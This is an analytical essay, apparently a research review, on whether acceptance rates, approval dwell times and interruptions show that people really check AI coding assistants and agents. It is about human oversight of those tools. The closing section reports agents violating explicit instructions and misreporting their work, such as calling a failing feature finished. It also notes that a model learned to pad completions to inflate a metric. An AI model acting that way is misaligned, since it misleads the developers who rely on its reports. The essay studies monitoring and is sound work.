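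An edit after acceptance is modest evidence that the programmer had not looked properly at the suggestion before pressing Tab. Even when there is an edit, the programmer is still more likely than not to have verified the suggestion before accepting it. Changing a line usually requires looking at it, so an edit also shows that somebody looked at the suggestion eventually.

The calculation leaves out programmers who accept a suggestion and never look at it. Suppose that, of the 1,000 accepted suggestions, programmers check 700 first, defer checking 200, and never check or edit the other 100. Then 768 suggestions are unedited, and the 100 that were never checked make up 13% of these, compared with 10% of all acceptances. An unedited suggestion is therefore slightly more likely than average to be one that was never checked. So the absence of edits can count as evidence for checking first if the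 realistic alternative is checking later, or against it if the alternative is not checking at all.

It's also risky to take the two probabilities from this study and apply them to other logs. If programmers defer on a share *d* of acceptances, the share they edit is

0.53*d* + 0.18(1 − *d*) = 0.18 + 0.35*d*

In the GitHub data, 54% of accepted suggestions had changed in some way after ten minutes. Putting 0.54 into the formula gives an impossible deferral share of 103%. If only larger changes count as edits, the figure drops to 24%, and the formula gives a plausible deferral share of 17%. Both calculations use the same data and ten-minute window, so the result depends almost entirely on how large a change must be to count as an edit.

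The sample is also small. The 0.53 rests on 61 deferrals, and if those were independent, the true value could easily be anywhere between 0.40 and 0.65. The 42% would then lie between about 36% and 47%. The real uncertainty is larger because the 61 cases come from at most 21 people. Eleven of the participants had never used Copilot before, and 19 worked in Python. They used the August 2022 version of Copilot on assigned tasks and would never have to maintain the code. People may check more when they know they are in a study, or less when a bug has no consequences.

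Newer studies show other reasons why programmers edit accepted suggestions, and these have little to do with when they checked them. In *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a study of Amazon's completion tool, participants accepted text they didn't particularly need because it resembled what they were about to write. One accepted the phrase "Write a program that prints your favorite color" and then deleted more than half of it. That participant may have read the suggestion properly and accepted it to save typing.

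In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) followed 5,831 accepted completions from 1,141 developers who had agreed to share their code. They used a language model to classify successive versions of the code. Of these versions, 56% changed what the code did, 14% improved its quality, 10% adjusted details such as names and values, and 9% removed the completion. A change in functionality could mean that the developer had spotted a mistake or had moved on to the next part of the task.

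Removal is easier to interpret. Developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the completion. In most of these cases someone must have looked at the code and decided against it, even though the suggestion counts as a success in the acceptance rate. The figures may not hold for completions in general, because the researchers kept only histories they could reliably trace, which excluded most of the developers in their original pool.

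Counting deletions across a whole editor is less informative, because the count doesn't show whether people deleted the AI's code or their own, or whether they had found anything wrong with it. *Evolving with AI* (2026) found that AI users' deletions grew by about 102 a month, compared with 7.6 among non-users, although half of the people surveyed thought AI hadn't changed how often they edited their code.

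### A test with wrong suggestions

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether people who accept more suggestions also check less. They built Clover, a completion tool that offers one line at a time, and gave it to students in a programming course at Temple University. During a standard exercise, Clover occasionally suggested a line that didn't fit what the students were doing, such as one that lowered a counter when the program needed to raise it. The students didn't know about these planted suggestions. A student who accepted one without immediately correcting it failed the check.

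In this class, a high acceptance rate went with poor checking. Among the 55 students in the analysis, those who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab also failed far more checks. The correlation was 0.73, much stronger than any correlation in the productivity survey.

Some of that correlation comes from how the two measures work. If one student accepts 60% of suggestions at random and another accepts 10%, they will fail about 60% and 10% of the checks. A class of such students would show a very high correlation without reading any suggestions. But students who read every suggestion would fail few checks, however many good suggestions they accepted. The result therefore suggests that many of the frequent accepters weren't doing much to separate good suggestions from bad ones, but comparing each student's acceptance of planted and ordinary suggestions would show this more clearly.

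All the students in the classroom worked on the same exercise with the same model, so suggestion quality probably differed little between them, and differences in acceptance mostly reflected the students. In a company's logs, however, a high acceptance rate may just mean that someone writes predictable code, much as a high approval rate may mean that an agent rarely proposes anything bad.

Clover's data also show that the acceptance rate depends heavily on what counts as an acceptance. The average student accepted about 17 suggestions with Tab and left them alone, accepted about 18 and immediately modified them, and ignored about 36. Hutchison and colleagues count the modified suggestions as rejections, which gives an overall acceptance rate of about 25%. Counting every Tab press as an acceptance would give nearly 50% for the same students. Students also occasionally typed out a suggestion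 by hand, which a log of Tab presses alone would record as a rejection.

Hutchison and colleagues conclude that none of these measurements reliably captures critical engagement on its own. Passing the checks hardly predicted whether students solved the exercise. Students who ran their code more often, which teachers usually consider good practice, tended to fail more checks. Some of these students may have accepted lines quickly and relied on running the program to find mistakes.

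### Raising the rate without changing the user

Companies also use the acceptance rate to decide which models to release, which gives them a reason to raise it. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2022 that this could encourage artificial changes, such as cutting each suggestion in half.

Suppose a tool shows 100 suggestions and users accept 27. The company then changes the tool to show only the first half of each suggestion, and to offer the second half if the user accepts the first. If users behave as before, they accept 27 first halves and then the 27 second halves. The tool has now shown 127 suggestions and users have accepted 54, so the acceptance rate has risen from 27% to about 43%, even though the same code ends up in the files.

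GitHub later described a milder version of this problem in *The road to better completions*. The company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also optimises for accepted and retained characters, the amount of suggested text that users accept and keep. But longer suggestions can inflate this measure. During training, an early version of the model learned to write overly long completions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary commentary.

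A tool can also raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. GitHub reported this pattern for next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that proposes changes to existing code. With the May 2025 update, the rate at which it showed suggestions fell by 18.8% and the acceptance rate rose by 23.2%. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.812 × 1.232 ≈ 1). With the November update, the show rate fell by 24.5% and the acceptance rate rose by 26.5%, so users accepted about 4.5% fewer. This may well be a better product, since people had complained about too many suggestions. But the acceptance rate rose because the tool left out suggestions that users would have passed over, and the increase doesn't indicate any change in how carefully people read the rest.

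The most detailed recent evidence comes from the randomised experiments in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*. In one, the Microsoft teams kept the model fixed and changed only how the editor displayed its output. The editor normally shows the first part of a suggestion as soon as it arrives, then reveals the rest. When the teams turned this off for some users, accepted suggestions per user fell by 10%, partly because those users saw 6.5% fewer suggestions. The number of characters that users had kept after 30 seconds fell by only about 1%, well within the margin of error of 5.5 percentage points. A change in presentation can therefore change how often people accept suggestions, with little detectable effect on how much code they keep.

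The reverse happened when the teams replaced two older models with a single new one. Users accepted about as many suggestions as before, but the number of characters they kept after 30 seconds fell by 13%. An acceptance count alone would not have shown this drop. After the teams adapted the editor to the new model, the difference in retained characters shrank to about 3% and was no longer statistically significant.

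Dismissals can change for equally mundane reasons. In another experiment, once a user had ignored a suggestion, the editor stopped showing it again in a different form. Dismissals fell by 22%, while acceptances and retained characters stayed about the same. Users had fewer repeats to dismiss, but someone comparing the logs from before and after the change might have concluded that they had become less critical.

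Developers of completion tools now usually combine several measures, and acceptance is still a common one. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* relies mainly on the share of new text that comes from completion, and also reports the acceptance rate. *Structure-Aware Corpus Construction and User-Perception-Aligned Metrics for Large-Language-Model Code Completion* (2025) proposes metrics for scoring models without users, but judges those metrics by how closely they follow the daily adoption rate. These are reasonable ways to find out whether people want a suggestion, but they don't show whether people checked the code.

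### From suggested text to commands

The first difference between agents and completion tools is what happens when the user does nothing. A programmer can ignore a code suggestion and keep typing, which is logged as a rejection or as no response. Ignoring an agent's approval prompt leaves the task unfinished, and the quickest way to continue is usually to allow the action. The same inattentive person could therefore have a low acceptance rate with a completion tool and a high approval rate with an agent, so comparing 27% with 97% doesn't show whether programmers have become less careful.

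Putting off the check can also be much riskier with an agent's command than with a code suggestion. A programmer can still read and undo a suggestion after accepting it, so checking afterwards is often sensible. But if she allows `bash scripts/reset_db.sh` and plans to read the script later, the database may be empty by then. Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers spent extra time verifying suggestions after accepting them. When a command can't be undone, checking at that stage would be too late.

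Edits can't show whether a user checked an action that leaves the project's code unchanged. When a programmer corrects a bad line of code she accepted, telemetry can record the edit. A command that deletes records or sends a message may not change the code, so she has nothing to edit and there is no accepted code whose persistence can be measured.

Agents' file edits are more like completions, because the user can inspect and revert the resulting text. But the probabilities of 0.18 and 0.53 don't apply to these edits either. They describe people who were writing the code themselves and accepting a few lines at a time, whereas an agent can change many files before the user looks at any of them, and can make the next correction itself. To get comparable probabilities for agents, researchers would have to repeat the labelling with people who use agents, and treat edits and commands separately.

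## Can the time before a click show whether the user read the action?

Dwell time, the time between a prompt appearing and the user's click, can show that a user answered too quickly to have read the whole prompt. It can't show that a slower user did read it, because someone who answers after a minute may have spent that minute on the phone or in another window. Dwell time is still attractive as evidence because it covers the moments before a command runs, when checking can still prevent harm.

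### What a fast answer rules out

People typically read English silently at 175 to 300 words per minute, or about three to five words per second. Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026) use this range in *From Tokens to Structure*, an eye-tracking study of how people read code.

Suppose an agent shows a programmer a prompt with 60 words she hasn't seen before, and she allows it after one second. Reading 60 words takes 12 to 21 seconds at speeds within the range. Reading them in one second would require a speed of 3,600 words per minute, so she can't have read the whole prompt. If the prompt contains only `git status`, a harmless command that lists changed files, one second is enough because she has seen the command hundreds of times and recognises it at a glance.

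A fast answer is stronger evidence against full reading than a slow answer is for it. If nobody can read the 60-word prompt in under 12 seconds, a faster answer has a likelihood ratio of zero and rules out full reading. Everyone who reads the prompt in full takes at least 12 seconds, so the ratio for a slower answer is one divided by the share of non-readers who also take that long. If a fifth of non-readers are slow because they left their desks, the ratio is 5, which is useful evidence of reading. If most people leave the agent running in the background and four fifths of non-readers are slow, the ratio is only 1.25.

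A fast refusal also differs from a fast approval, because refusing a prompt safely usually takes less reading. If a programmer reads four words of a long prompt and spots a command that deletes her home folder, she has checked it well enough to refuse it. To approve a long prompt safely, she has to know that nothing in it is harmful.

An expert may be able to check an action without reading the whole prompt. Su and colleagues cite earlier research in which expert programmers read code selectively and out of order, and *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that reviewing a permission request doesn't necessarily mean reading it in full. A one-second approval of a long prompt therefore shows that the user didn't read all of it. They may have glanced at the riskiest part or simply trusted the agent.

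### Setting the threshold

A single cutoff for all prompts, such as two seconds, would misclassify many answers. The minimum reading time depends on how much the user still has to read when the prompt appears, as these invented cases show.

| What the user still has to read | Words | At 300 words per minute | At 175 words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new 60-word prompt | 60 | 12 s | 21 s |
| The same prompt, after 45 of its words appeared in the agent's earlier output | 15 | 3 s | 5 s |
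| `git status` | 2 | 0.4 s | 0.7 s |
| A 100-word script that a short command would run | 100 | 20 s | 34 s |

These reading speeds are for ordinary prose. Code and file paths probably take longer, so these minimum times are conservative. But a user who has seen a 60-word prompt many times may need less time, because they can recognise it from its shape and look only at the part that changes.

The second row matters because agents often explain what they are about to do before they ask for approval. However, users don't necessarily read the text on their screen. Su and colleagues put the output of GPT-5 models at about 99 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of a word), which is at least 20 times as fast as people read. In their interviews, 60% of participants said they don't start reading AI-generated code until it has finished appearing. Some switch to another tab while they wait.

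The user might have read the words that were already visible, so an analyst who wants to rule out reading should subtract all of them, but shouldn't assume that she read them. This lowers the threshold, so the analyst can rule out full reading for fewer approvals.

The last row covers short commands that don't show what they will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 of the 290 reports involved approval prompts that gave users too little information about what a command would do to their files. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A programmer can read `bash scripts/reset_db.sh` in half a second, but if the script is 100 words long and she approves the command after five seconds, she hasn't opened and read the script.

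### Why slow answers are ambiguous

Dwell time includes the time a user takes to notice the prompt, to read and think about it, and to press a key. Noticing the prompt can take by far the longest. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), analyses a week of GitHub Copilot use in June 2026. After a user's message, the agent worked for a median of 63 seconds, but one run in ten lasted more than six and a half minutes. A user who expects a run of several minutes has good reason to do something else, so a prompt that appears halfway through may wait until she comes back.

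The wait can be very long. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) examines harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, and reports that four of the five it tested wait for an answer without a time limit. If a prompt appears at six in the evening and the user answers at nine the next morning, its dwell time is 15 hours. (Delays of hours are also common in pull-request review.)

Several prompts can also be open at once, and the dwell time for the second then includes the time the user spent on the first. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* warns against designs with a single slot for the current request, because an answer can then go to a request the user never saw. The log would record an approval with a dwell time close to zero, even though the user may have read the prompt she thought she was answering.

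### Splitting answers into fast and slow groups

Instead of choosing a cutoff by hand, researchers can estimate one with a response-time mixture model. The model assumes that the recorded times come from two groups, one rapid and one effortful, each with its own typical time and spread. If a share *p* of answers is rapid, the overall distribution of times *t* is

*p*·R(*t*) + (1 − *p*)·E(*t*)

where R and E are the distributions for rapid and effortful answers. A common choice for both is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. It suits response times because they can't be negative and usually include a few very slow ones. A computer finds the values of *p*, R and E that best match the data. The probability that an answer given after time *t* was rapid is then

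*p*·R(*t*) ÷ [*p*·R(*t*) + (1 − *p*)·E(*t*)]

*From Delegation to Action Approval* used this method in 2026 to screen its survey respondents. Pilot participants had taken a median of 24 minutes, so the initial plan was to reject anyone who finished in under 12. But the completion times of 379 respondents recruited mainly through social media and referrals fell into two visible groups. A mixture of two log-normal distributions fitted these times much better than a single one, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. A time of 13.2 minutes was equally likely to belong to either group, and the paper excluded the 251 of these respondents who finished in under 13 minutes.

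The method is reasonable for a survey because everyone answers roughly the same questions. Even in a survey, the cutoff separates the two groups imperfectly, since under the model someone who took 13.2 minutes is equally likely to belong to either.

Approval prompts vary far more than survey forms. Suppose a log contains 1,000 approvals, with 600 clustered around one second and 400 around six. With a moderate spread in both groups (a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale), the model would put the cutoff at about 2.6 seconds, and an analyst might conclude that users approved 60% of the prompts without reading them. But the same times could come from users who read everything, if 600 of the prompts were short, familiar commands and 400 were new prompts of about 30 words. The model separates the approvals only by time, so treating the fast group as careless is the analyst's assumption.

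Before using the method on approval prompts, researchers would need to fit it separately to each group of prompts with similar length and familiarity, and to allow for time when the user was away. They would then need to compare its labels with an independent measure of attention, such as whether users catch planted actions, using prompts and users left out of the fitting. If users catch many more planted actions when the model labels their answers effortful, the labels are related to checking, but if the catch rates are the same, the labels are useless for this purpose. Researchers would also need to repeat the comparison when the prompt's design changes, because an extra button or menu can slow everyone down.

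Anthropic's test with planted commands could have supplied such data, but the company reported only whether testers approved the command, without their response times.

### Timing compared with attention

Some evidence links timing to attention for code suggestions. In the study by Mozannar and colleagues, programmers labelled what they had been doing while each suggestion was on the screen. They took an average of 3.96 seconds (standard deviation 8.6) to accept suggestions they verified first, and 3.25 seconds (standard deviation 3.3) to accept those they planned to check later. The two sets of times overlap so heavily that one could rarely tell from the times alone which suggestions the programmer had verified first.

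These suggestions averaged about 70 characters, so even careful reading took little time. The time before a click might separate readers from non-readers better when prompts are long.

Eye tracking does not rely on people's memories. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files, averaging 77 lines each. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool. They rotated the labels so that a given passage was labelled for some participants but not for others.

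The eye tracker recorded how long participants' eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming.

Participants looked at labelled code for longer, especially when it was complex. For one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. But the length of their eye jumps hardly changed, and the researchers conclude that participants spent more time without reviewing more thoroughly, although many had said they did.

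Jump length is an imperfect measure of thoroughness, because a reviewer can think harder about a line without moving her eyes differently. The researchers inserted faults in the files but didn't measure whether participants found them, so the extra time may have helped participants find more faults. The researchers cite earlier work in which the time people spent looking at buggy code correlated with the number of bugs they found.

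The result is still relevant to approval prompts. An eye tracker counts only the time someone spends looking at the code, while the time before a click may also include a glance at the phone. If looking at code for 60% longer doesn't necessarily mean reading it more closely, then taking 60% longer to click is even weaker evidence of closer reading.

Su and colleagues found something similar with viewing time almost fixed. They showed 53 people with basic Java experience three short programs, each for up to 34 seconds, followed by quizzes. One program appeared all at once and the other two appeared gradually, at about reading speed. In the 44 people with usable eye data, gradual display made their eyes pause less often but for longer, and jump back to earlier lines less, so people read quite differently in roughly the same time.

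The two gradual displays also produced different eye movements. One revealed the code character by character, and the other revealed its structure first. Yet average scores on the seven-question comprehension quiz were almost identical, at 4.93 and 5.00, so even a detailed record of where people look is not a simple measure of how much they understand.

*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) is closer to the kind of study needed to validate dwell time. It tracked the gaze of 28 participants and recorded their actions in the code editor while they checked and repaired Copilot's code. But participants in all these eye-tracking studies knew that their task was to read or repair code, whereas a programmer who sees an approval prompt usually wants to get on with something else. A version for agents would show approval prompts in the middle of a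 real task and record both the user's gaze and the click.

### Timing in clinical alerts

Electronic health records show pop-up alerts that clinicians have to answer before they can continue, much as an approval prompt pauses an agent. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) analysed about 1.2 million alerts shown to 3,796 clinicians at Duke University's health system over 17 months. Clinicians closed 67% of alerts about inpatients in under three seconds, and 26% in under two.

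Three seconds is long enough to read some alerts but not others. One alert, "Allergies have not been verified during this encounter", takes between 1.6 and 2.7 seconds to read. Another uses about 30 words to warn that the clinician has ordered ordinary blood products for a patient who appears to need irradiated ones. A clinician who reads fast enough to finish the first alert in 1.6 seconds could read only about half of the second in three seconds.

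Elias and colleagues think many of the closings in under two seconds were probably habitual, but they can't rule out that clinicians recognised the alerts and decided quickly. They faced the same difficulty in interpreting responses to a new alert about high blood pressure. The median response time fell from 10 seconds in the first two months to 6 seconds from the third month on. Clinicians may have learned what the alert contained or stopped reading it.

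Clinicians spent a median of 5.2 seconds on patient-safety alerts and 2.6 seconds on other types. They may have slowed down because the content mattered, but safety alerts were also rarer, possibly harder to interpret, and more likely to require typing or a change to an order. For inpatients, the median was 2.2 seconds for alerts that clinicians simply accepted and 7.1 seconds for those that required a typed answer or a choice from a menu. Adding a menu to an agent's approval prompts could therefore increase dwell times without getting users to read more.

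Elias and colleagues excluded response times above ten minutes because the clinician had probably turned to something else. This would remove the delay when a prompt is left open overnight, but not the delay from a two-minute phone call.

Slow responses can also come from people who put the task off. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, a study of smoking alerts at cancer clinics, found that staff spent an average of 53 seconds per patient visit completing a screening alert and 52 seconds postponing one. Some of the postponing time may come from alerts that reappeared during the same visit, but the total time still doesn't show whether staff did the screening or postponed it.

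People's next action can be more informative than how long they wait. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* examined 616 alerts that primary care physicians had chosen to open. The physicians went straight to the patient's record after 34% of the alerts, and after 55% of those that recommended a medication. The other alerts stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds, which is long enough to read 44 to 75 words but doesn't show that anyone did. Similarly, a user of a coding agent might open `reset_db.sh` while the prompt is open. That would be good evidence that she looked beyond the command, although a user who already knows the script has no reason to open it.

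None of these studies gives a cutoff that agent developers could use. Even for clinical alerts, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in a review of systematic reviews that the criteria for identifying alert fatigue are poorly defined.

### Timing data from coding agents

No company that makes a coding agent appears to have published how long users take to answer its approval prompts. Liu and colleagues had records from 13.5 million Copilot sessions, including the duration and outcome of each tool call, but the fields they describe don't include this response time.

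The closest data come from *TraceLab*. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected logs of everyday work with Claude Code and Codex, initially from 43 developers. The public data leave out approval events. For Codex, however, the researchers can subtract the tool's running time from the total time between the agent's request and the recorded result. The difference includes any wait for approval, as well as delays in starting the command.

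The SyFI TraceLab website reports a median difference of 0.16 seconds across 338,000 tool calls. The difference was at most 0.31 seconds for 90% of calls and more than 10.2 seconds for 1%. The researchers describe these figures as an upper limit on waiting, not a measurement of approvals.

In 0.31 seconds, a person could read one or two words and would barely have time to notice a prompt and press a key. At least 90% of the calls therefore probably ran without anyone answering a prompt, so the median of a sixth of a second isn't evidence that developers approve commands that quickly. The remaining calls may include real approvals, but they also include slow starts and other delays, so the trace can't show how long people took to decide.

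A blog post by 15 Research Lab, based on 12 deployments of AI agents, reports a median of 8 seconds for pop-up approvals inside an application, with 5% taking longer than 34 seconds. Without independent confirmation, this is weak evidence. Even if the median is right, 8 seconds is enough to read 23 to 40 words, so whether it suggests that users read the prompts depends on how long and how familiar the prompts were.

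Organisations that use Claude Code could collect better data by turning on both tracing and detailed logging. They could then calculate a minimum reading time for each command and count the approvals that came sooner. They would still need to know what else the prompt displayed and what the user had already seen before they could treat this count as a lower limit on the number of prompts that users approved without reading in full.

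## Do interruptions show that users are watching?

Dwell time can be measured only when a prompt appears, and many experienced users have turned prompts off. They can still interrupt the agent while it is working. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt more often than new users, and it interprets this as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent.

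The study is decent evidence that some experienced users sometimes watch the agent, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a bad action, because interruptions can become more frequent without anyone paying closer attention.

### Auto-approval and interruptions rise together

Anthropic found that among people who signed up after September 19, 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

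Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

Anthropic argues that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it runs, so they rarely need to stop the agent halfway. Experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. The best argument for this explanation is that the interruption rate nearly doubled as auto-approve use rose. It should have fallen if people were turning on auto-approve and then ignoring the agent. Anthropic makes the fairly modest claim that the pattern "indicates some form of active monitoring".

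But Anthropic also treats a fall in interventions as good news. Among its own employees, the average number of human interventions per session dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic says these users needed to intervene less often, which is plausible because a better agent gives people less to correct. It also means that a rise or fall in interventions can't by itself show whether people are supervising well.

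### Other explanations for the rise

A user who no longer gets prompts can object to an action only by interrupting. A programmer who doesn't want `bash scripts/reset_db.sh` to run can click "No" under manual approval, but has to stop the agent under auto-approve. She is equally attentive in both cases, but only stopping the agent counts as an interruption. Anthropic partly concedes this, noting that the default settings pushed new users towards approving actions one by one.

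A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose that users of any experience interrupt a share *m* of turns in manual sessions and a share *u* in auto-approved ones, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. To match Anthropic's figures for new and experienced users,

0.8*m* + 0.2*u* = 5%

0.6*m* + 0.4*u* = 9%

The solution is *m* = 1% and *u* = 21%, so the switch to auto-approve would explain the whole rise only if people interrupted auto-approved turns 21 times as often as manual ones. If *u* were 10%, *m* would have to be 3.75% to match the rate for new users. The rate for experienced users would then be 6.25%, and the switch would account for just over one of the four extra percentage points. The switch probably explains only part of the rise.

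Turn length may matter more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which a model rated how expert the user seemed at the task. Each prompt led to about five agent actions in a typical novice session and 12 in an expert one, so the agent had more than twice as many chances per prompt to do something worth stopping when it worked for an expert.

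If those figures also applied to new and experienced users, 100 turns by new users would contain 500 actions and five interruptions, or one per 100 actions. For experienced users, 100 turns would contain 1,200 actions and nine interruptions, or 0.75 per 100 actions. This comparison is rough, because someone can run hundreds of sessions and still be new to the task at hand. But it shows that the rise in interruptions with experience could disappear or reverse if interruptions were counted per action instead of per turn.

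Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. In its data, people interrupt more as tasks become more complex. If the agent makes twice as many mistakes on hard tasks, a user who is no more attentive than before will find twice as many reasons to stop it.

Task difficulty doesn't fully explain how often users interrupt, however. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, gave 20 people the same ten web tasks, such as finding a job listing or a flight within a budget, and let them choose ten more. An agent carried out each task in the browser, and participants could pause it or take over. Some rarely stepped in while others often did, and the researchers found these habits consistent across tasks.

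If people have such habits, the rise could come from a change in which users remain. Anyone who signed up after September 19 and reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published its study had averaged about five sessions a day, which is unusually heavy use. Suppose that 80 of 100 new users interrupt 4% of turns and the other 20 interrupt 9%, for an average of 5%. If only those 20 are still there at 750 sessions, the average rises to 9%, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

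### Breakdowns that would separate the explanations

Anthropic can link a user's sessions, so it could test most of these explanations with data it already has.

| Explanation for the rise | What to compare | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Users without prompts object by interrupting | Manual and auto-approved sessions, separately | The rate stays flat within each kind |
| Turns get longer | Interruptions per minute of unattended work | The rate per minute stays flat or falls |
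| Tasks get harder | Tasks of similar difficulty | The rate stays flat at each level |
| Different people stay | The same people, early and late | Each person's rate stays flat |
| Users monitor more effectively | Turns with and without an agent error | Users stop a larger share of the turns with errors |

The switch to auto mode in August 2026 also tests the explanation about prompts. Many new users now start without routine prompts, so if that explanation matters, their interruption rate should have jumped then. The size of the jump would be hard to interpret, though, because the classifier now blocks some actions that users might have interrupted.

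The most informative comparison separates turns where the agent made a mistake from turns where it didn't, because users can interrupt more often and still oversee the agent less well. Suppose new users run 1,000 turns, 60 of which contain a serious mistake. They interrupt 40 of those and 10 others (5% of all turns). Experienced users run 1,000 turns on harder work, and 200 contain a serious mistake. They interrupt 60 of those and 30 others (9%). The experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often, but they let 140 of the 200 mistakes continue, while the new users let 20 of the 60 continue. Measuring this properly would require someone to grade the agent's work without knowing which turns the user had stopped.

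Knowing when in a turn users interrupt would also help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices, intermediates and experts supervised a robot in the same scenarios. The novices intervened early, while the other two groups waited until the robot met an obstacle. A count of interruptions would not show this difference.

### Reasons for interrupting

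Anthropic had Claude read 500,000 interruptions in context and group them by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive". In 7%, users had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% the requirements had changed. These five reasons account for 68% of the interruptions.

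These reasons require very different amounts of attention. A user who corrects an agent's mistake must have seen some of what it was doing, while one who concludes that it is hanging needs only to notice that it hasn't finished. Even the 32% is a mixture, because a programmer who remembers that she forgot to mention the test database can interrupt without having read any of the agent's output.

If new and experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, new users interrupt about 1.6% of turns to add context or make a correction, and experienced users about 2.9%. But the mix may well change with experience. If experienced users run longer tasks, more of their interruptions could come from impatience. A breakdown of reasons by experience would show whether corrections account for much of the higher rate among experienced users.

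Some careful interruptions happen before the agent has made any mistake. Guo and colleagues found that people sometimes stopped the web agent to prevent errors, especially ones they couldn't undo, on tasks they had already had to repeat. A comparison based only on agent errors would count these stops as unnecessary. Other stops have more to do with the controls than with the agent. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) observed people sharing a creative workspace with an agent and found that users who weren't sure how to intervene ended the agent's work altogether.

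### What silence means

Even an interruption that corrects a mistake shows only that the user was paying attention at that moment. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* describes turns in which users left the agent alone at first and began watching later. A programmer who stops an agent after eight minutes may not have watched any of the first seven.

Experienced Claude Code users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. In some of these turns they watched and had no objection, in others they were doing something else, and in others they saw a problem but decided to raise it after the agent had finished. Waiting is often easier. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that users in the public coding sessions it analysed interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back in 45.7%. Half of all Claude Code turns end within about 45 seconds, so users often have little time to interrupt.

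If a user doesn't interrupt the agent, that is very weak evidence about whether she was watching. Suppose that users interrupt 10% of the turns they watch. They also interrupt 2% of the turns they don't watch, because the agent seems to be taking too long. An interruption is then five times as likely if the user was watching than if she wasn't. A turn with no interruption is 0.92 times as likely (90% ÷ 98%), which barely changes the odds that she was watching.

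Heavy users may also have several agents to watch. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that 86.6% of its most engaged users started a chat while another agent was running. Among users between the 50th and 90th percentiles of engagement, 25.2% did. Someone with three agents running can check on each in turn but can't follow them all continuously. If Anthropic's heaviest users work the same way, this is a problem for its interpretation, because they are the people it describes as monitoring.

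Monitoring also protects against some harms much better than others. If an agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, a user who checks after five can stop it and undo the edits, but a command like `bash scripts/reset_db.sh` may finish before even an attentive user can stop it.

### Why the figures for human involvement are upper bounds

Anthropic has less information about agents that other companies build on its models through its API, the interface their software uses to send requests to Claude. It can't reliably link those requests into sessions, so it can't follow a user from one action to the next. Instead, it used Claude to assess individual tool calls from their context, including the conversation so far.

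In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. That share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

Anthropic checked some of Claude's judgments by hand and found that they were nearly always right when no human was identified, but sometimes wrong when one was. These errors can occur when a conversation contains text written by a person who isn't directing the agent, such as a message the agent is meant to moderate.

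Correcting such errors can only lower the total. If one in ten of the "human involved" labels were wrong, the true share would be 73% × 0.9, or about 66%. If three in ten were wrong, it would be 51%. Anthropic doesn't give the error rate, so we can conclude only that the true share is at most about 73%.

The gap between simple and complex tasks is even less certain, because knowing the upper bound for each share doesn't show how far apart the true shares are. If 20% of the labels were wrong for simple tasks and 5% for complex ones, the true shares would be about 70% and 64%, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to six.

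The figures could be too low if a company has an employee review the agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't see. The 73% is therefore an upper bound only on the involvement visible around a tool call. Involvement is also a much looser standard than checking, since a person can take part in a conversation without examining the action that follows.

### Problems that nobody reported

Pushback seems to be a more direct measure, because a user who complains about a mistake has evidently noticed it. In the largest study of this kind, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 projects. They looked for misalignments, which they define as breakdowns between what a developer asked for or intended and what the agent did.

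In the study, a misalignment counts only if the developer corrects the agent or pushes back in the conversation. A language model searched each session for such episodes, and a second pass discarded those that the conversation didn't support, which reduced 29,896 candidates to 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of those and judged 93% to be genuine. They also read 30 sessions in full and found that the method had captured most of the valid episodes. So this is a good count of the problems developers complained about.

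In the most common kind of episode, at 38%, the agent violated an explicit instruction. In 27% it misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it misreported its own work, for example by saying that a feature was finished when it still failed. (An episode can belong to more than one category.)

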